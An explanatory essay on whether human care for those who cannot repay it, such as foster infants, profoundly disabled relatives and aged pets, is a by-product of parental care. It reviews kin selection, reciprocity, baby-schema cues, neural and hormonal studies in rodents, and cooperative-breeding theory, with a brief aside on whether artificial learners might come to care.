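# Is care for those who cannot repay it a by-product of parental care?

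## Why care that is never repaid needs an explanation

Humans look after many non-reciprocators, meaning individuals who cannot, now or later, return the benefit of the care they receive. They feed and soothe strangers' babies, help severely disabled adults with daily life for decades, and pay for the treatment of pets close to death. Biologists and psychologists disagree about where this care comes from. Some trace it to parental care. They argue that natural selection equipped people to respond strongly to their own helpless young, and that other helpless creatures happen to set off the same response. Others argue that selection favoured wider care in its own right, or that reasoning and culture extended concern further than instinct would have.

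Suppose a foster carer takes in a newborn boy for six weeks while an adoption goes through. She loses sleep and most of her working hours. If she breastfed him, she would also need more food. McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, put the extra at 670 kilocalories a day for a mother who feeds her infant only breast milk. The boy may well grow up able to repay a kindness, but he will not remember her and will probably never learn her name.

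In another house a woman looks after her adult brother, who has had a profound intellectual and physical disability since birth. She feeds him, washes him and turns him in bed at night, and she has refused work in other towns to keep caring for him. Most disabled people give help as well as receive it, but his disability is so severe that he cannot. Down the road a man looks after a deaf, arthritic dog that once guarded the house and that no treatment will make able to guard it again. He carries the dog up and down the stairs, cleans the floor after it and pays for three kinds of medicine.

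Such care is a problem for evolutionary theory because whatever the carer gives to someone else is no longer available for the carer's own reproduction. According to McCullough and Pedersen, a gene that made its bearers give benefits to others should, other things being equal, become less common than a mutant that made them keep those benefits. Biologists have two standard explanations of how helping can spread despite this disadvantage. Both explain ordinary help between relatives and friends well, but both need an extra step to explain the care given by the foster carer, the sister or the owner of the dog.

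### Kinship

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied the older of the two explanations. A gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other bodies, and relatives are the likeliest place to find copies. Biologists call the process kin selection. In Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the central quantity is relatedness, r, the fraction of one individual's genes that another can be expected to carry by descent from a shared ancestor. Hamilton split a helper's effect on a relative into two parts. A fraction r of the benefit goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The remainder goes to other genes, in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it does not affect which way selection pushes. Only the first part has to outweigh the helper's loss. The result, now known as Hamilton's rule, is that selection favours helping when

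rb > c

where b is the gain to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both measured in lifetime reproduction.

Suppose a woman gives up one child she would otherwise have had (c = 1), and her full sister can then raise three children who would otherwise have died (b = 3). Full siblings have r = 1/2, so rb = 1.5, which is more than c, and a gene that inclines people to give such help spreads. If only one of the sister's children had been saved, rb would be 0.5 and the gene would become less common. For a full sibling, b must be more than twice c for the gene to spread. Hamilton gives four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a cousin, and r, the weight given to the benefit, falls to zero where the relationship is negligible.

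For the foster carer, r is about zero, so rb is also about zero however much the baby gains, and it cannot exceed any positive cost. Sharing most of their genes, as all humans do, does not make strangers count for more in Hamilton's accounting, because people who help one another cannot make a gene more common if everyone already carries it. *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (Dawkins, 1979) lists the belief that it does as one of the twelve.

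The rule's failure to explain care for the disabled brother is less obvious, because r is 1/2. But b counts only reproduction, so if he will never have children, care that adds thirty years to his life adds nothing to b. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, make the general point that a mechanism for keeping others alive needs explaining just as much as one that helps them reproduce. Care for the dog fails on both r and b, because the dog is another species and past breeding.

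Some biologists doubt that the theory built on Hamilton's rule deserves its standing. In *Evolution of eusociality*, Nowak and colleagues (2010) write of the theory's "rise and fall", mainly in reference to social insects. But the three cases are hard to reconcile with the rule even if its defenders are right about it.

### Exchange

The other standard explanation is reciprocal altruism, which the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Helping an unrelated individual can benefit the helper if that individual later helps in return, provided that helpers stop helping those who don't help back. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment on flycatchers, small birds that will attack an owl near a nest. Of 32 pairs that could help their neighbours, 30 attacked the owl near the pair that had helped them earlier, none attacked the owl near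 the pair that had not, and two stayed at home.

McCullough and Pedersen say that, in the simplest case, reciprocity can evolve when the chance that the same two individuals will interact again is greater than c/b, the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. If the receiver gains four times what the giver loses, that chance must be greater than one in four. They add that an individual loses more by missing out on a long partnership than by being cheated once, so selection should leave people inclined to help even when a meeting looks like a one-off. This might explain much of people's kindness to strangers on trains. It explains much less when the helper knows the favour will never be returned, as when someone nurses a dying dog.

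Tooby and Cosmides argue that ancestral hunter-gatherers choosing whom to help faced the same incentives as bankers, who prefer to lend to people who do not need the money because those in most need are the worst risks. Holding out a branch to a drowning neighbour takes little effort, and she is soon as useful as ever. Nursing someone for months takes far more effort with an uncertain outcome, and if the patient ends up permanently disabled, the helper gets nothing back. If exchange were the only reason to help, they write, selection might be expected to produce "hardhearted abandonment". To resolve this paradox, they propose that people make themselves irreplaceable, since a friend who provides something nobody else can is worth great effort to rescue. This partly explains loyalty to a companion who falls ill, but does little to explain care for a man who has needed it since birth and never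 had the chance to make himself useful.

### What parents spend

The theory does predict long, demanding, one-way care from parents to their children. A child has r = 1/2 with its parent, and a small child gains enormously from help because it would die without it. Dawkins insists that parental care is the most familiar case of caring for close kin and needs no separate principle.

The usual measure of what a caregiver gives up comes from *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (Trivers, 1972), which defines parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. Investment is measured in offspring forgone, which can differ widely from effort. A bird that drives a predator from the nest may burn very little energy, but Trivers counts this as a large investment because the bird runs a real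 risk of death. Human breastfeeding is also a large investment. McCullough and Pedersen note that it suppresses ovulation and that women in non-industrial societies typically breastfeed for two to three years, so each infant delays the next.

Caring for someone who cannot repay it takes the same time and energy as caring for one's own children. A woman who nurses a stranger's child for two years may delay a pregnancy of her own without helping to pass on her genes in return. Yet the care she gives looks much like any mother's, as does that of the sister who spoon-feeds her brother. This resemblance is the main reason so many writers have looked for the origin of such care in parental care.

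### Cause and motive

People often confuse the evolutionary question of why a disposition to care spread through the human population with the psychological question of what motivates a particular carer. The word "altruism" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, behaviour is altruistic when it increases other organisms' expected number of offspring and reduces that of the organism performing it. In everyday speech, the word applies only to acts done with the conscious intention of helping. Dawkins gives an extreme example of the biological usage, in which a lioness's bad teeth slow her eating at a kill. Because the rest of the pride get more meat, a gene for bad teeth is technically a gene for altruism, even though she does not intend to help them.

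Calling care for strangers a by-product is a claim about how it evolved, and whether it is sincere is a separate question. Suppose the foster carer feels tenderness for the newborn only because selection favoured tenderness towards one's own babies. She still feels tenderness for this boy and wants him to be well. Psychologists call this empathic concern, which means feeling for someone in need, as distinct from feeling what they feel. A mother's love for her own child has about as plain an evolutionary explanation as any emotion could have, yet nobody concludes that she is secretly trying to spread her genes. Tooby and Cosmides observe that many people are angry to hear that friendship rests on traded favours, and report real pleasure in helping without any thought of return. They don't dismiss these reports as self-serving.

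### Adaptations, by-products and mistaken recipients

An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its own effects on reproduction. Eyes, for example, spread because they let animals see. A by-product is a trait that exists because selection favored something else. McCullough and Pedersen's example is elephant dung, which greatly benefits dung beetles, though elephants don't produce it for the beetles' sake. An exaptation is a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and later came to serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew.

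To identify an adaptation, Tooby and Cosmides look for evidence of design, that is, features too well fitted to a task to have arisen by accident. Great harm to the helper is not enough evidence. They point out that a gazelle that walks towards a hidden lion greatly benefits the lion and does itself terrible harm, yet gazelles have no mechanism for feeding lions. By this standard, care for non-reciprocators is an adaptation in its own right, rather than a by-product, only if it has features that suit it to helping those who cannot repay and that parental care alone would not explain.

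The categories can also overlap. Dawkins imagines a bird whose parental behaviour follows the rule "feed anything that squawks inside your nest". If a young bird stays at home longer than usual, until the next brood hatches, the rule will lead it to feed its siblings. The first time this happens, it is an accident. But siblings are kin, so selection may favour the delay, which would give the parental rule a second function.

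The anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced two terms that make the idea of a mistaken recipient more precise. *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* (Sperber and Hirschfeld, 2004) defines a mechanism's proper domain as the things it evolved to handle, and its actual domain as everything that meets its input conditions. A snake detector's proper domain is snakes, but its actual domain includes some snake-shaped sticks. The two domains hardly ever coincide. Some snakes look like sticks and go undetected, and other species can exploit the mismatch, as hoverflies do when their stripes trigger the wasp detectors of birds that would otherwise eat them. People exploit it too, with masks and caricatures that trigger a capacity that evolved for faces. Sperber and Hirschfeld assume that the mind consists largely of specialised modules, which they admit is controversial, but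 the distinction applies to any mechanism that responds to cues, whether or not that assumption is right.

Some animals certainly care for young that are not their own, so the actual domain of their parental care is wider than its proper domain. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, reports that herring gulls accept strange chicks placed among their own for the first two or three days after hatching, but drive them off by the end of the first week. Chicks begin to wander at about that age. Before then, any chick in the nest is almost certainly the gull's own, so telling chicks apart would gain the gull very little. Among terns, the ground-nesting sooty tern learns to recognize its young within four days, while the tree-nesting noddy never does. A single act of care can therefore fail Hamilton's rule even when the disposition behind it satisfies the rule, because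 selection depends on the disposition's average effect across the situations that trigger it.

Hamilton was willing to call the awkward cases, such as birds that feed the young of other species, "biological error", meaning rare events in unusual circumstances. He was less sure about emperor penguins, which reportedly foster eagerly after losing a chick, and wondered whether a parent at that stage might need a chick in the brood pouch to conserve heat. The label is even harder to apply to people. Human care that is never repaid is common and goes on for years, and the carer is often fully aware of whose child, or what species, they are feeding.

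### Three positions, and a question about machines

Researchers disagree about how to explain such care in humans. Some hold that it is parental care directed at the wrong recipient, triggered by cues such as a baby's cry or an infant-like face. Others argue that selection directly favoured care beyond one's own offspring, perhaps because human ancestors raised their young with help from others in the group. Still others give the main role to reasoning and culture, which extended a narrower concern to creatures that instinct alone would have left out. Another suggestion is that people help the helpless to impress observers. These explanations are compatible, and care for the baby, the brother and the dog may well involve different combinations of them.

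Which of them is right also bears on whether an artificial learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour in response to data or reward, would come to care for those who cannot repay it. A trait is contingent if it depends on particulars of ancestry, body or history that could have been different. Having five fingers is probably contingent, since some of the earliest four-limbed animals had seven or eight digits. A trait is convergent if many lineages or learners reach it from different starting points. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved eyes with lenses separately.

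"The learner cares" can mean at least three things. The learner may represent need, meaning it can tell that someone is hungry or in pain and predict what would help. It may value relieving need, and give up other things it wants in order to do so. Or it may only copy creatures who relieve need, as a toddler pats a crying baby because her father does. A learner can come to represent need much more easily than it can come to value relieving it, and it can use what it knows to do harm. A competent torturer has to know what hurts, and Tooby and Cosmides call the ability to grasp how actions affect others a two-edged sword because it makes extortion and revenge possible as well as cooperation.

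If human care for those who cannot repay it is parental care directed at the wrong recipient, it looks contingent on mammalian descent, because a learner that never had young to raise has no parental response to misdirect. If such care came mostly from reasoning, a learner that reasons well might develop it from a quite different start. If selection favoured wider care directly, whether a learner developed it would depend on whether anything in its training resembled the pressures on human ancestors. Copying makes all of this harder to test. A program trained on the behaviour of people who care may behave much as they do, and its behaviour would then be poor evidence of convergence, because the care it copied came from mammals.

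## The view that it is parental care set off by the wrong recipient

Charles Darwin discussed care for the helpless in *The Descent of Man* (1871), more than ninety years before Hamilton published his rule. He noted that civilised societies build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate people who might otherwise have died of smallpox, and he worried about the effect on later generations. He thought this help was "mainly an incidental result of the instinct of sympathy", not something people did for their own benefit. Humans first acquired that instinct for life in groups, he argued, and it later became "more tender and more widely diffused". He added that people could not suppress their sympathy, even when they had rational grounds to, without damaging the noblest part of their nature.

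An incidental result is roughly what biologists now call a by-product. But parental care is only part of Darwin's account. He thought that affection between parents and their young lay at the base of the social instincts, and that pleasure in company probably grew out of it. He also thought that natural selection had strengthened sympathy directly, because communities with many sympathetic members would flourish and raise more children. On this account, selection favoured sympathy for useful neighbours, and help for people who could never be useful was a side effect.

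In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), the British psychologist William McDougall held that what he called the parental instinct, whose characteristic emotion was tenderness, was the source of "all tender emotions and truly benevolent impulses". He thought it responds most strongly to one's own child but extends to others by resemblance. He described people who cannot sit still when they hear any child cry. In his view, even a happy child can arouse tenderness because its feebleness suggests that it needs protection, and so can a young animal, especially one in distress. He traced moral indignation to the same instinct, since a person moved to protect a child becomes angry with whoever threatens it.

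McDougall said little about which features of a child prompt care. In *Die angeborenen Formen möglicher Erfahrung* ("The Innate Forms of Possible Experience", 1943), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz listed features including a large head, a high and bulging forehead, large eyes set low in the face, round cheeks, short thick limbs and clumsy movements. Later researchers usually add a small nose. Lorenz called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, and argued that people respond to them with tenderness without having to learn to. His best-known illustration places a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese dog and a robin beside a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole. Most people find the first group more endearing, though only one of the four is human.

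If Lorenz was right, the proper domain of the response is human babies, and its actual domain includes anything with enough of the features that trigger it. The foster carer's newborn has all of them. The old dog may have kept some, depending on its breed. The disabled brother is a grown man and may have none.

### Dawkins on rules that misfire

Lorenz described what triggers parental care, and Richard Dawkins gave the best-known explanation of why the wrong recipient would set it off. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he discussed wild animals that adopt orphans and thought that most such adoptions were "a misfiring of a built-in rule". His rule of feeding whatever squawks in the nest could misfire in this way. Dawkins supposed that such mistakes were too rare for selection to have made the maternal instinct more discriminating.

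Dawkins acknowledged that his theory fits less well with bereaved monkey mothers, who sometimes steal another female's baby and look after it. He considered this a double mistake, because the thief wastes her own effort and also frees a rival to breed again. He conceded that some readers might count it as evidence against his theory. Selection should act more strongly against a double mistake than an ordinary one, so his explanation of why the behavior persists depends heavily on his assumption that it seldom happens.

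Thirty years later, in *The God Delusion* (2006), Dawkins extended the idea to human kindness in general. He compared the pity people feel for a weeping stranger, who is unrelated and cannot repay them, with the desire they feel for a partner who cannot have children. Couples who use contraception still want sex although they know it will not produce a baby, and people still pity a stranger who they know will never return the favour. Dawkins called both "blessed, precious mistakes" and insisted that he used "misfiring" only in its Darwinian sense, without suggesting that people should stop.

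But the two books describe different mistakes. The rule in *The Selfish Gene* is a parental one. The explanation in *The God Delusion* is mainly that ancestral humans lived in small groups, where nearly everyone they met was a relative or could return a favour. A rule of kindness to the people nearby would have served them well, and in a modern city the same rule benefits strangers. That would make kindness to strangers a by-product of kin selection and exchange, with no special role for babies. Evidence that people respond to infant-like faces would support the earlier argument but neither support nor weaken the later one.

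### Batson's four steps

A rule that misfires can explain why someone picks up a crying baby. It less obviously explains six weeks of night feeds, or why a sister rearranges her working life around her brother's needs. She has to notice that he is uncomfortable, work out why, and find something that helps. The American psychologist C. Daniel Batson has proposed an account, "generalized parental nurturance", that allows for this kind of intelligence.

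Batson is best known for the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern gives people a motive whose final goal is the other person's welfare. He wanted to know how genes could have made such a motive possible. He questioned the evidence for the usual answers, including kin selection, reciprocal altruism and group selection, and doubted whether they help explain a motive and not just a pattern of behaviour.

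His own account combines four evolutionary developments. It begins with parental nurturance in mammals, whose young cannot survive without it. Humans then became able to see others as sentient beings with intentions of their own, which lets a parent recognise even subtle needs. A mother can tell a hungry cry from a tired one, or foresee that fireworks will frighten her daughter. Tender, empathic emotion also became an important part of human parental care, so a parent who recognises a need wants to help. Finally, humans developed cognitive capacities that let them extend this feeling to individuals who are not their offspring.

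The foster carer's experience fits this account easily. She inherited the mammalian disposition to nurture, she understands what the newborn needs, and she feels tenderly towards him even though she knows he is not hers. The account also fits the sister and the owner of the dog, which is its great advantage over Lorenz's, because the recipient of care does not have to look like a baby. The carer only has to perceive a need and regard the one who has it with something like a parent's concern. Batson and his colleagues also tested whether people feel more for an injured child or dog than for an injured adult like themselves.

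But the account depends most on its final step, which is the vaguest of the four. People do not feel parental tenderness towards everyone whose needs they understand. A nurse may feel it for one patient and not for another with the same illness, and soldiers have understood what their enemies needed without feeling it for them. Batson's account does not settle why concern extends to some recipients and not others. If the reason is culture or moral reasoning, then parental care explains the emotion but not who receives it.

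### Retrieving pups and rescuing strangers

The psychologist Stephanie Preston gives the most detailed version of the view in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013). Her subject is what she calls altruistic responding, in which someone perceives another's distress or need and helps despite an immediate disadvantage to themselves. She compares a person who rushes to save a stranger with a rat that carries a stray pup back to the nest, and argues that the two behaviours are homologous, meaning that both descend from the same mechanism in a shared ancestor. Homologous traits can look quite different, as a bat's wing and a human arm do.

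Preston supports the comparison with ten factors that she believes the two behaviours share. Some concern who helps and how. Animals other than mothers retrieve pups, just as strangers rescue strangers, and in both cases the helper needs the physical skill to do it. In both, an urge to approach competes with an urge to keep away. Vulnerability like a newborn's, obvious distress and the pleasure of close contact all make a response more likely. The remaining four factors are physiological:

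- the hormone oxytocin;
- the brain's dopamine reward system, which makes animals work for many kinds of reward, including food;
- the cingulate cortex;
- the orbitofrontal cortex.

Experiments on rats show how the competing urges might work. A virgin female rat that meets pups for the first time usually avoids them because their smell is strange to her. The smell activates a pathway through the amygdala, a region involved in fear, to parts of the hypothalamus that drive avoidance. If she lives with pups for several days, her avoidance fades and she begins to care for them. In a mother, the hormones of late pregnancy and birth produce this change much faster. A small region at the front of the hypothalamus, the medial preoptic area (MPOA), then acts on the dopamine system, and the rat approaches the pup and carries it home. Preston suggests that a human bystander is in a similar position,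 and that people who know what to do in an emergency are more likely to act because uncertainty does not hold them back.

One old experiment shows how strong the urge to retrieve young can be. In *Babies by Bar-Press* (1969), the psychologist W. E. Wilsoncroft gave mother rats a bar that delivered a pup down a chute. A mother would press the bar, carry the pup to her nest and press again. One rat did this for hours and collected far more pups than any rat could have given birth to, most of them not hers. She had no limit on how many pups she would collect, presumably because no wild rat ever had such a supply. The experiment shows a parental mechanism operating far outside its proper domain. It is weaker evidence about rescuing strangers, since every recipient was a rat pup.

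Preston does not treat all such help as a mistake, though. She writes that the system already directs help to kin and non-kin alike "under conditions that are largely adaptive". The response requires vulnerability, visible distress and a helper who is able to act, so it will mostly occur when help can do a lot of good without too great a burden on the helper. In a small group of ancestral humans, the recipient would often have been a relative or a useful companion. Preston adds that once the basic response was in place, group-living primates gained further benefits from helping, such as returned favours.

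This qualification makes her account more plausible but harder to tell apart from its main rival. If helping non-kin was beneficial on average, selection may have preserved or sharpened the response for that reason. The mechanism would still have come from parental care, but helping others would be an exaptation, or even an adaptation in its own right, and only some of the resulting care would be a by-product. Care for people who cannot reciprocate is the part most likely to be one. Preston's conditions also fit an emergency better than a lifetime of care, since a man who has needed help every day for forty years may show no sudden distress.

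### Does helping adults use the parental circuit?

Researchers can test Preston's proposal about the brain, at least in rodents, by studying the MPOA. According to the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, damage to this region in female rats abolishes pup retrieval, grooming and nest building, although the animals can still move and perceive normally. Researchers have since obtained similar results in mice, marmosets and sheep. If comforting an adult depends on the same neural mechanisms, interfering with the MPOA should reduce comforting too.

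Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this in mice in 2026. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that mice that were more attentive to pups also tended to comfort stressed adults more, by grooming them, and that general sociability did not account for the link. The researchers then silenced the MPOA neurons that became active when a mouse interacted with pups, and the mice groomed stressed adults less.

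They also ran the test in the opposite direction. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* reprints their paper's abstract, which reports that neurons active while a mouse comforted an adult were necessary for grooming pups. A pathway from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area, where many of the brain's dopamine cells lie, controlled both behaviours. Both were accompanied by dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. The region, output pathway and reward signal are the ones we would expect from Preston's model.

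This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of care share a mechanism, because the researchers changed the circuit and observed the effect. It does not settle which kind came first. The case that parental care did rests on comparison between species, since all mammals nurse their young and far fewer seem to console adults. The two sets of neurons are also "partially overlapping", according to the abstract, so some of the cells involved in comforting adults may have no role in parenting. And a shared circuit is compatible with later selection for helping adults, just as feathers had another use before they were selected for flight.

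Mice will also make an effort for pups that are not theirs. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which females had to cross a pool to reach three pups. Mice dislike water, so the researchers made the rescue harder by starting with an empty pool, then filling it to 3 millimetres and then to 20. They tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that were unrelated to the pups but had lived with the mothers since mid-pregnancy. They expected the mothers to do better.

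As the water rose, the mothers became slower to cross and their care got worse, while the virgins held up well, though they were clumsier and often dropped the pups. The difference may have more to do with the mothers' dislike of water than with their attachment to the pups, since they avoided the pool more than the virgins did even when there was nothing on the other side. Prokofeva and colleagues suggest that nursing mice may need to save energy. In the deepest water, only six of the virgins and five of the mothers retrieved any pups. The result does show that a female that has never given birth will endure measurable hardship to rescue another's young, which is the first of Preston's ten factors. But the researchers had checked beforehand that these virgins would nurture pups, so they were not a random sample.

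To find the brain regions involved, the team trained virgin females to free pups from paper-covered tubes behind the pool, and compared four mice that succeeded with three that opened no tubes. The rescuers had more recently active cells in part of the preoptic area that is important for parenting, and also in the cingulate cortex and other regions that earlier studies had linked to helping adults. Preston's theory predicts this mixture, but with only seven animals the test is weak. In a stricter analysis that accounted for measuring both halves of each brain, only two regions still differed clearly, and both were in the hindbrain rather than the preoptic area.

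Other work suggests that comforting behaviour towards adults has more than one source. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice that groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. The mice did this when their own stress came to match the cagemate's. The behaviour depended on vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin, acting on amygdala cells that, like the MPOA, send signals to the ventral tegmental area. Another animal's pain may therefore activate the same reward system through the amygdala, so the parental hub need not be the only route.

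### The trouble with oxytocin

Oxytocin has had the most public attention of Preston's ten factors. The body releases it during birth and breastfeeding, and popular writers have called it the love hormone. When Preston wrote, the animal evidence for its role in care looked strong. Much of it came from prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. The review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes an experiment in which researchers increased the number of oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens of female voles, which then gave more care to unfamiliar pups. This is very close to what the by-product view needs, a parental hormone that makes animals care for young that are not theirs.

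Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested the idea by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the oxytocin receptor gene. They confirmed that the animals' brains had no working receptors. If attachment depended on oxytocin acting through this receptor, these voles should not have formed pairs or looked after their pups.

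They did both. Given a choice between a partner and a stranger, voles without the receptor preferred to huddle with the partner, as normal voles do. The researchers observed parents from two of the three lines during the first days after birth. These parents spent as much time in the nest and in contact with their pups as normal parents, and the mothers nursed for as long. But the mothers weaned fewer pups, and the survivors weighed less. Berendzen and colleagues attribute this to a problem with the release of milk or to some subtle fault in nursing. They also cite an earlier finding that male voles without the receptor still care for pups that are not their own, which is the behaviour most relevant to care for those who cannot repay it.

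The result shows that a vole can be a caring parent without oxytocin receptors, but not that the hormone is irrelevant in a normal vole. These animals had lacked the receptor since conception, and other pathways may have compensated as their brains developed. The researchers looked for signs of this in vasopressin and found none, though they could not exclude subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act on a vasopressin receptor. The older experiments mostly used drugs in adults, whose brains had no time to adjust, but those drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor. The effects of lacking the receptor also differ between species. Mice without it cannot release milk, and all their pups die soon after birth.

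The finding does limited damage to Preston's theory. She claimed that oxytocin supports both retrieving pups and helping others, which can be true even if something else can take its place. But if parental care can proceed without the receptor, the presence of the hormone is poor evidence that human kindness has a parental origin. Some writers have relied on such evidence, treating a rise in oxytocin, or a change in behaviour after a dose of it, as a sign that parental machinery is at work. Trials that gave people oxytocin to treat social difficulties have had mixed results, as Berendzen and colleagues note. The evidence from the MPOA now supports the claim of shared origin better than the evidence from hormones does.

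### Parental feelings in people without children

Psychologists cannot silence neurons in human volunteers to test whether this makes them worse foster carers, so they have relied on questionnaires and short experiments. Mark Schaller, at the University of British Columbia, has used these methods to develop McDougall's idea into what he calls the parental care motivational system, a set of evolved mechanisms that produce protective and nurturing responses. He expects everyone who develops normally to have this system, whether or not they are parents, and expects superficial cues such as big eyes and small noses to activate it.

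Schaller and his colleagues measure the strength of people's motivation to give parental care with the Parental Care and Tenderness questionnaire, which has separate scales for protecting and nurturing. Parents score higher on average than non-parents, and women higher than men, but scores vary widely within each group. Among people without children, those with higher scores form better impressions of baby-faced men. This gives Lorenz a little direct support, since the men are adults and only their faces are infantile. People with higher scores also more strongly prefer partners who seem likely to be responsible parents.

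Non-parents with higher scores also judge people who break moral rules more harshly, even when researchers control for empathic concern. In a study of 410 adults by Hofer, Schaller and colleagues (2017), some participants judged wrongdoing by adults and others judged the same acts by children. More parental people were harsher towards the adults and more forgiving towards the children. The protective scale accounted for the harshness and the nurturing scale for the forgiveness. McDougall had called the parental instinct "the great spring of moral indignation" a century earlier.

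The same protectiveness can turn against outsiders. Gilead and Liberman (2014) asked 450 Americans, most of them without children, about their attitudes to Arab Americans. Some participants had first thought about caring for a child. Some read about a threat from the group, and others about a natural disaster. Thinking about caregiving increased prejudice among those who had read about the threat from the group. The foster carer's tenderness for the newborn might therefore come with greater suspicion of strangers.

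This hostility counts slightly in favour of a parental origin. Infants need guarding as well as feeding, so a mechanism for keeping them alive would need to produce hostility as well as tenderness. If selection had simply favoured kindness to people in general, there would be no particular reason for the tenderest people to be the harshest judges, or for thoughts of a child to make outsiders seem worse. Beall and Schaller (2017) found another sign of a parental mechanism. They showed 92 people without children pictures of either abandoned kittens and puppies or abandoned furniture, and those who saw the animals reported less interest in short-term sexual relationships. In a companion study, people who imagined an erotic encounter felt less tenderness towards babies. Biologists expect a trade-off between seeking mates and raising young, and seeing kittens and puppies seems to shift people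 towards raising young much as seeing babies would.

None of these studies measures sustained care like that of the man who has been carrying his arthritic dog upstairs for a year, which is the kind that needs explaining. They measure answers on a scale, which may change after a few minutes of looking at puppies. The questionnaire results are correlations, so something else, perhaps a strict and affectionate upbringing, could produce both the tenderness and the harsh judgements. In social psychology, experiments that briefly shift people's thoughts and then measure their attitudes have also often failed to replicate. Schaller leaves open whether protection and nurturing belong to one system or two. He suggests that the protective side may have grown out of mechanisms for self-defence, in which case only the nurturing side would be parental in origin.

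### What the view predicts

If care for those who cannot repay it is parental care set off by the wrong recipient, infant-like cues should increase it. If two strangers are in equal need and equally unlikely to repay help, the one with the rounder face or higher cry should receive more. The same features should have a similar effect in other species, so a flat-faced puppy should attract more help than a long-faced one in the same condition. Rival accounts do not obviously predict this. If people help in order to impress observers, for example, their help should depend more on who is watching than on the recipient's infant-like features.

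Care should also weaken when the cues are missing, though versions of the view differ on how much. On Lorenz's version, a grown man with stubble and a deep voice should arouse much less tenderness than a baby, however great his need. Preston would expect helplessness and distress to make up some of the difference. Batson would expect need itself to be enough, provided that the carer perceives it and feels for him. A defender of the view can reply that helplessness is itself an infant-like cue, and the reply has some merit, since dependence is the most important fact about a baby. But the more cues count as infant-like, the less the view predicts. If every kind of need counted, no pattern of care could contradict it. Disabled adults are therefore a harder test of the view than babies or puppies.

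Finally, such care should persist where mistakes did little harm to ancestral parents' reproductive success, and should have become more selective where they did a lot. Hamilton's gulls fit this pattern, since they begin to reject strange chicks at about the age when chicks start to wander. Only harm under the conditions in which the response evolved counts, so the price of a modern vet is irrelevant. For humans, the prediction depends on how often ancestral adults handled babies that were not theirs, and how much doing so reduced their own reproductive success. Dawkins assumed that misplaced care was rare. If human ancestors were cooperative breeders, whose young regularly received care from adults other than their parents, then caring for someone else's baby was an everyday event, and selection had plenty of opportunity to stop it or favour it.

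## The view that care beyond one's own offspring was itself selected

The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that selection favoured care beyond one's own offspring. In Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, she proposes that upright apes in Africa began to share the care of their young early in the history of the genus *Homo*, about 1.8 million years ago. Alloparents (group members other than the parents) carried and fed the infants, which biologists call cooperative breeding. On Hrdy's account, this began long before language or brains of modern size. Children who could rely on several adults for food could grow up slowly, and this made bigger brains possible.

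Hrdy's argument starts from how much care a human child needs. Among the other great apes, the mother raises her infant alone. A chimpanzee, gorilla or orangutan mother is in contact with her infant almost constantly for six months, and an orangutan may nurse for seven years, so births are far apart. A human child depends on others for even longer, yet human mothers usually have the next baby while the last one still needs to be fed. Hrdy doubts that a foraging mother could have managed this without help.

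In all primates, infants attract other group members, especially young females, but a wild ape mother refuses to let anyone else hold hers. Hrdy thinks the mother's possessiveness decides whether a species shares care. The infants' wide appeal complicates her case a little, because interest in other females' babies seems to be older than shared care. The change in human ancestors may have been that mothers became willing to hand over their babies and helpers became willing to give them food.

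Shared care would also have changed the babies. An ape infant relies on one carer, who is already committed to it. A human infant with several possible carers does better if it can tell who is willing to help and engage them. Hrdy argues that selection favoured infants who were good at this, and that they grew into adults with an unusual interest in what other people think and feel.

Hrdy developed the idea partly to answer the question in the title of *Why Us and Not Them?*, a chapter of her book *Mothers and Others* (2009). Many writers suppose that humans became cooperative because it helped them fight their neighbours, but Hrdy replies that chimpanzees also stalk and attack their neighbours and would have gained just as much. Yet chimpanzees seem to care little about one another's welfare. The primatologist Joan Silk let them choose between a rope that fed only themselves and one that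 also fed the animal next door, and the other animal's food did not seem to affect their choice. Shared care and language are both among the things that separate humans from the other apes, and comparing humans and apes alone cannot show which difference came first or mattered most.

### How helping can pay

Cooperative breeding has evolved in about 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals, so biologists have many lineages in which to study what helpers gain. The most familiar explanation for helping is kinship. Many helpers still live with their parents, and under Hamilton's rule a young female who helps them raise one more full sibling gains as much as she would by raising a child of her own. Hrdy also notes in Natural History that mammal mothers with help wean their young sooner, and that many then breed again sooner.

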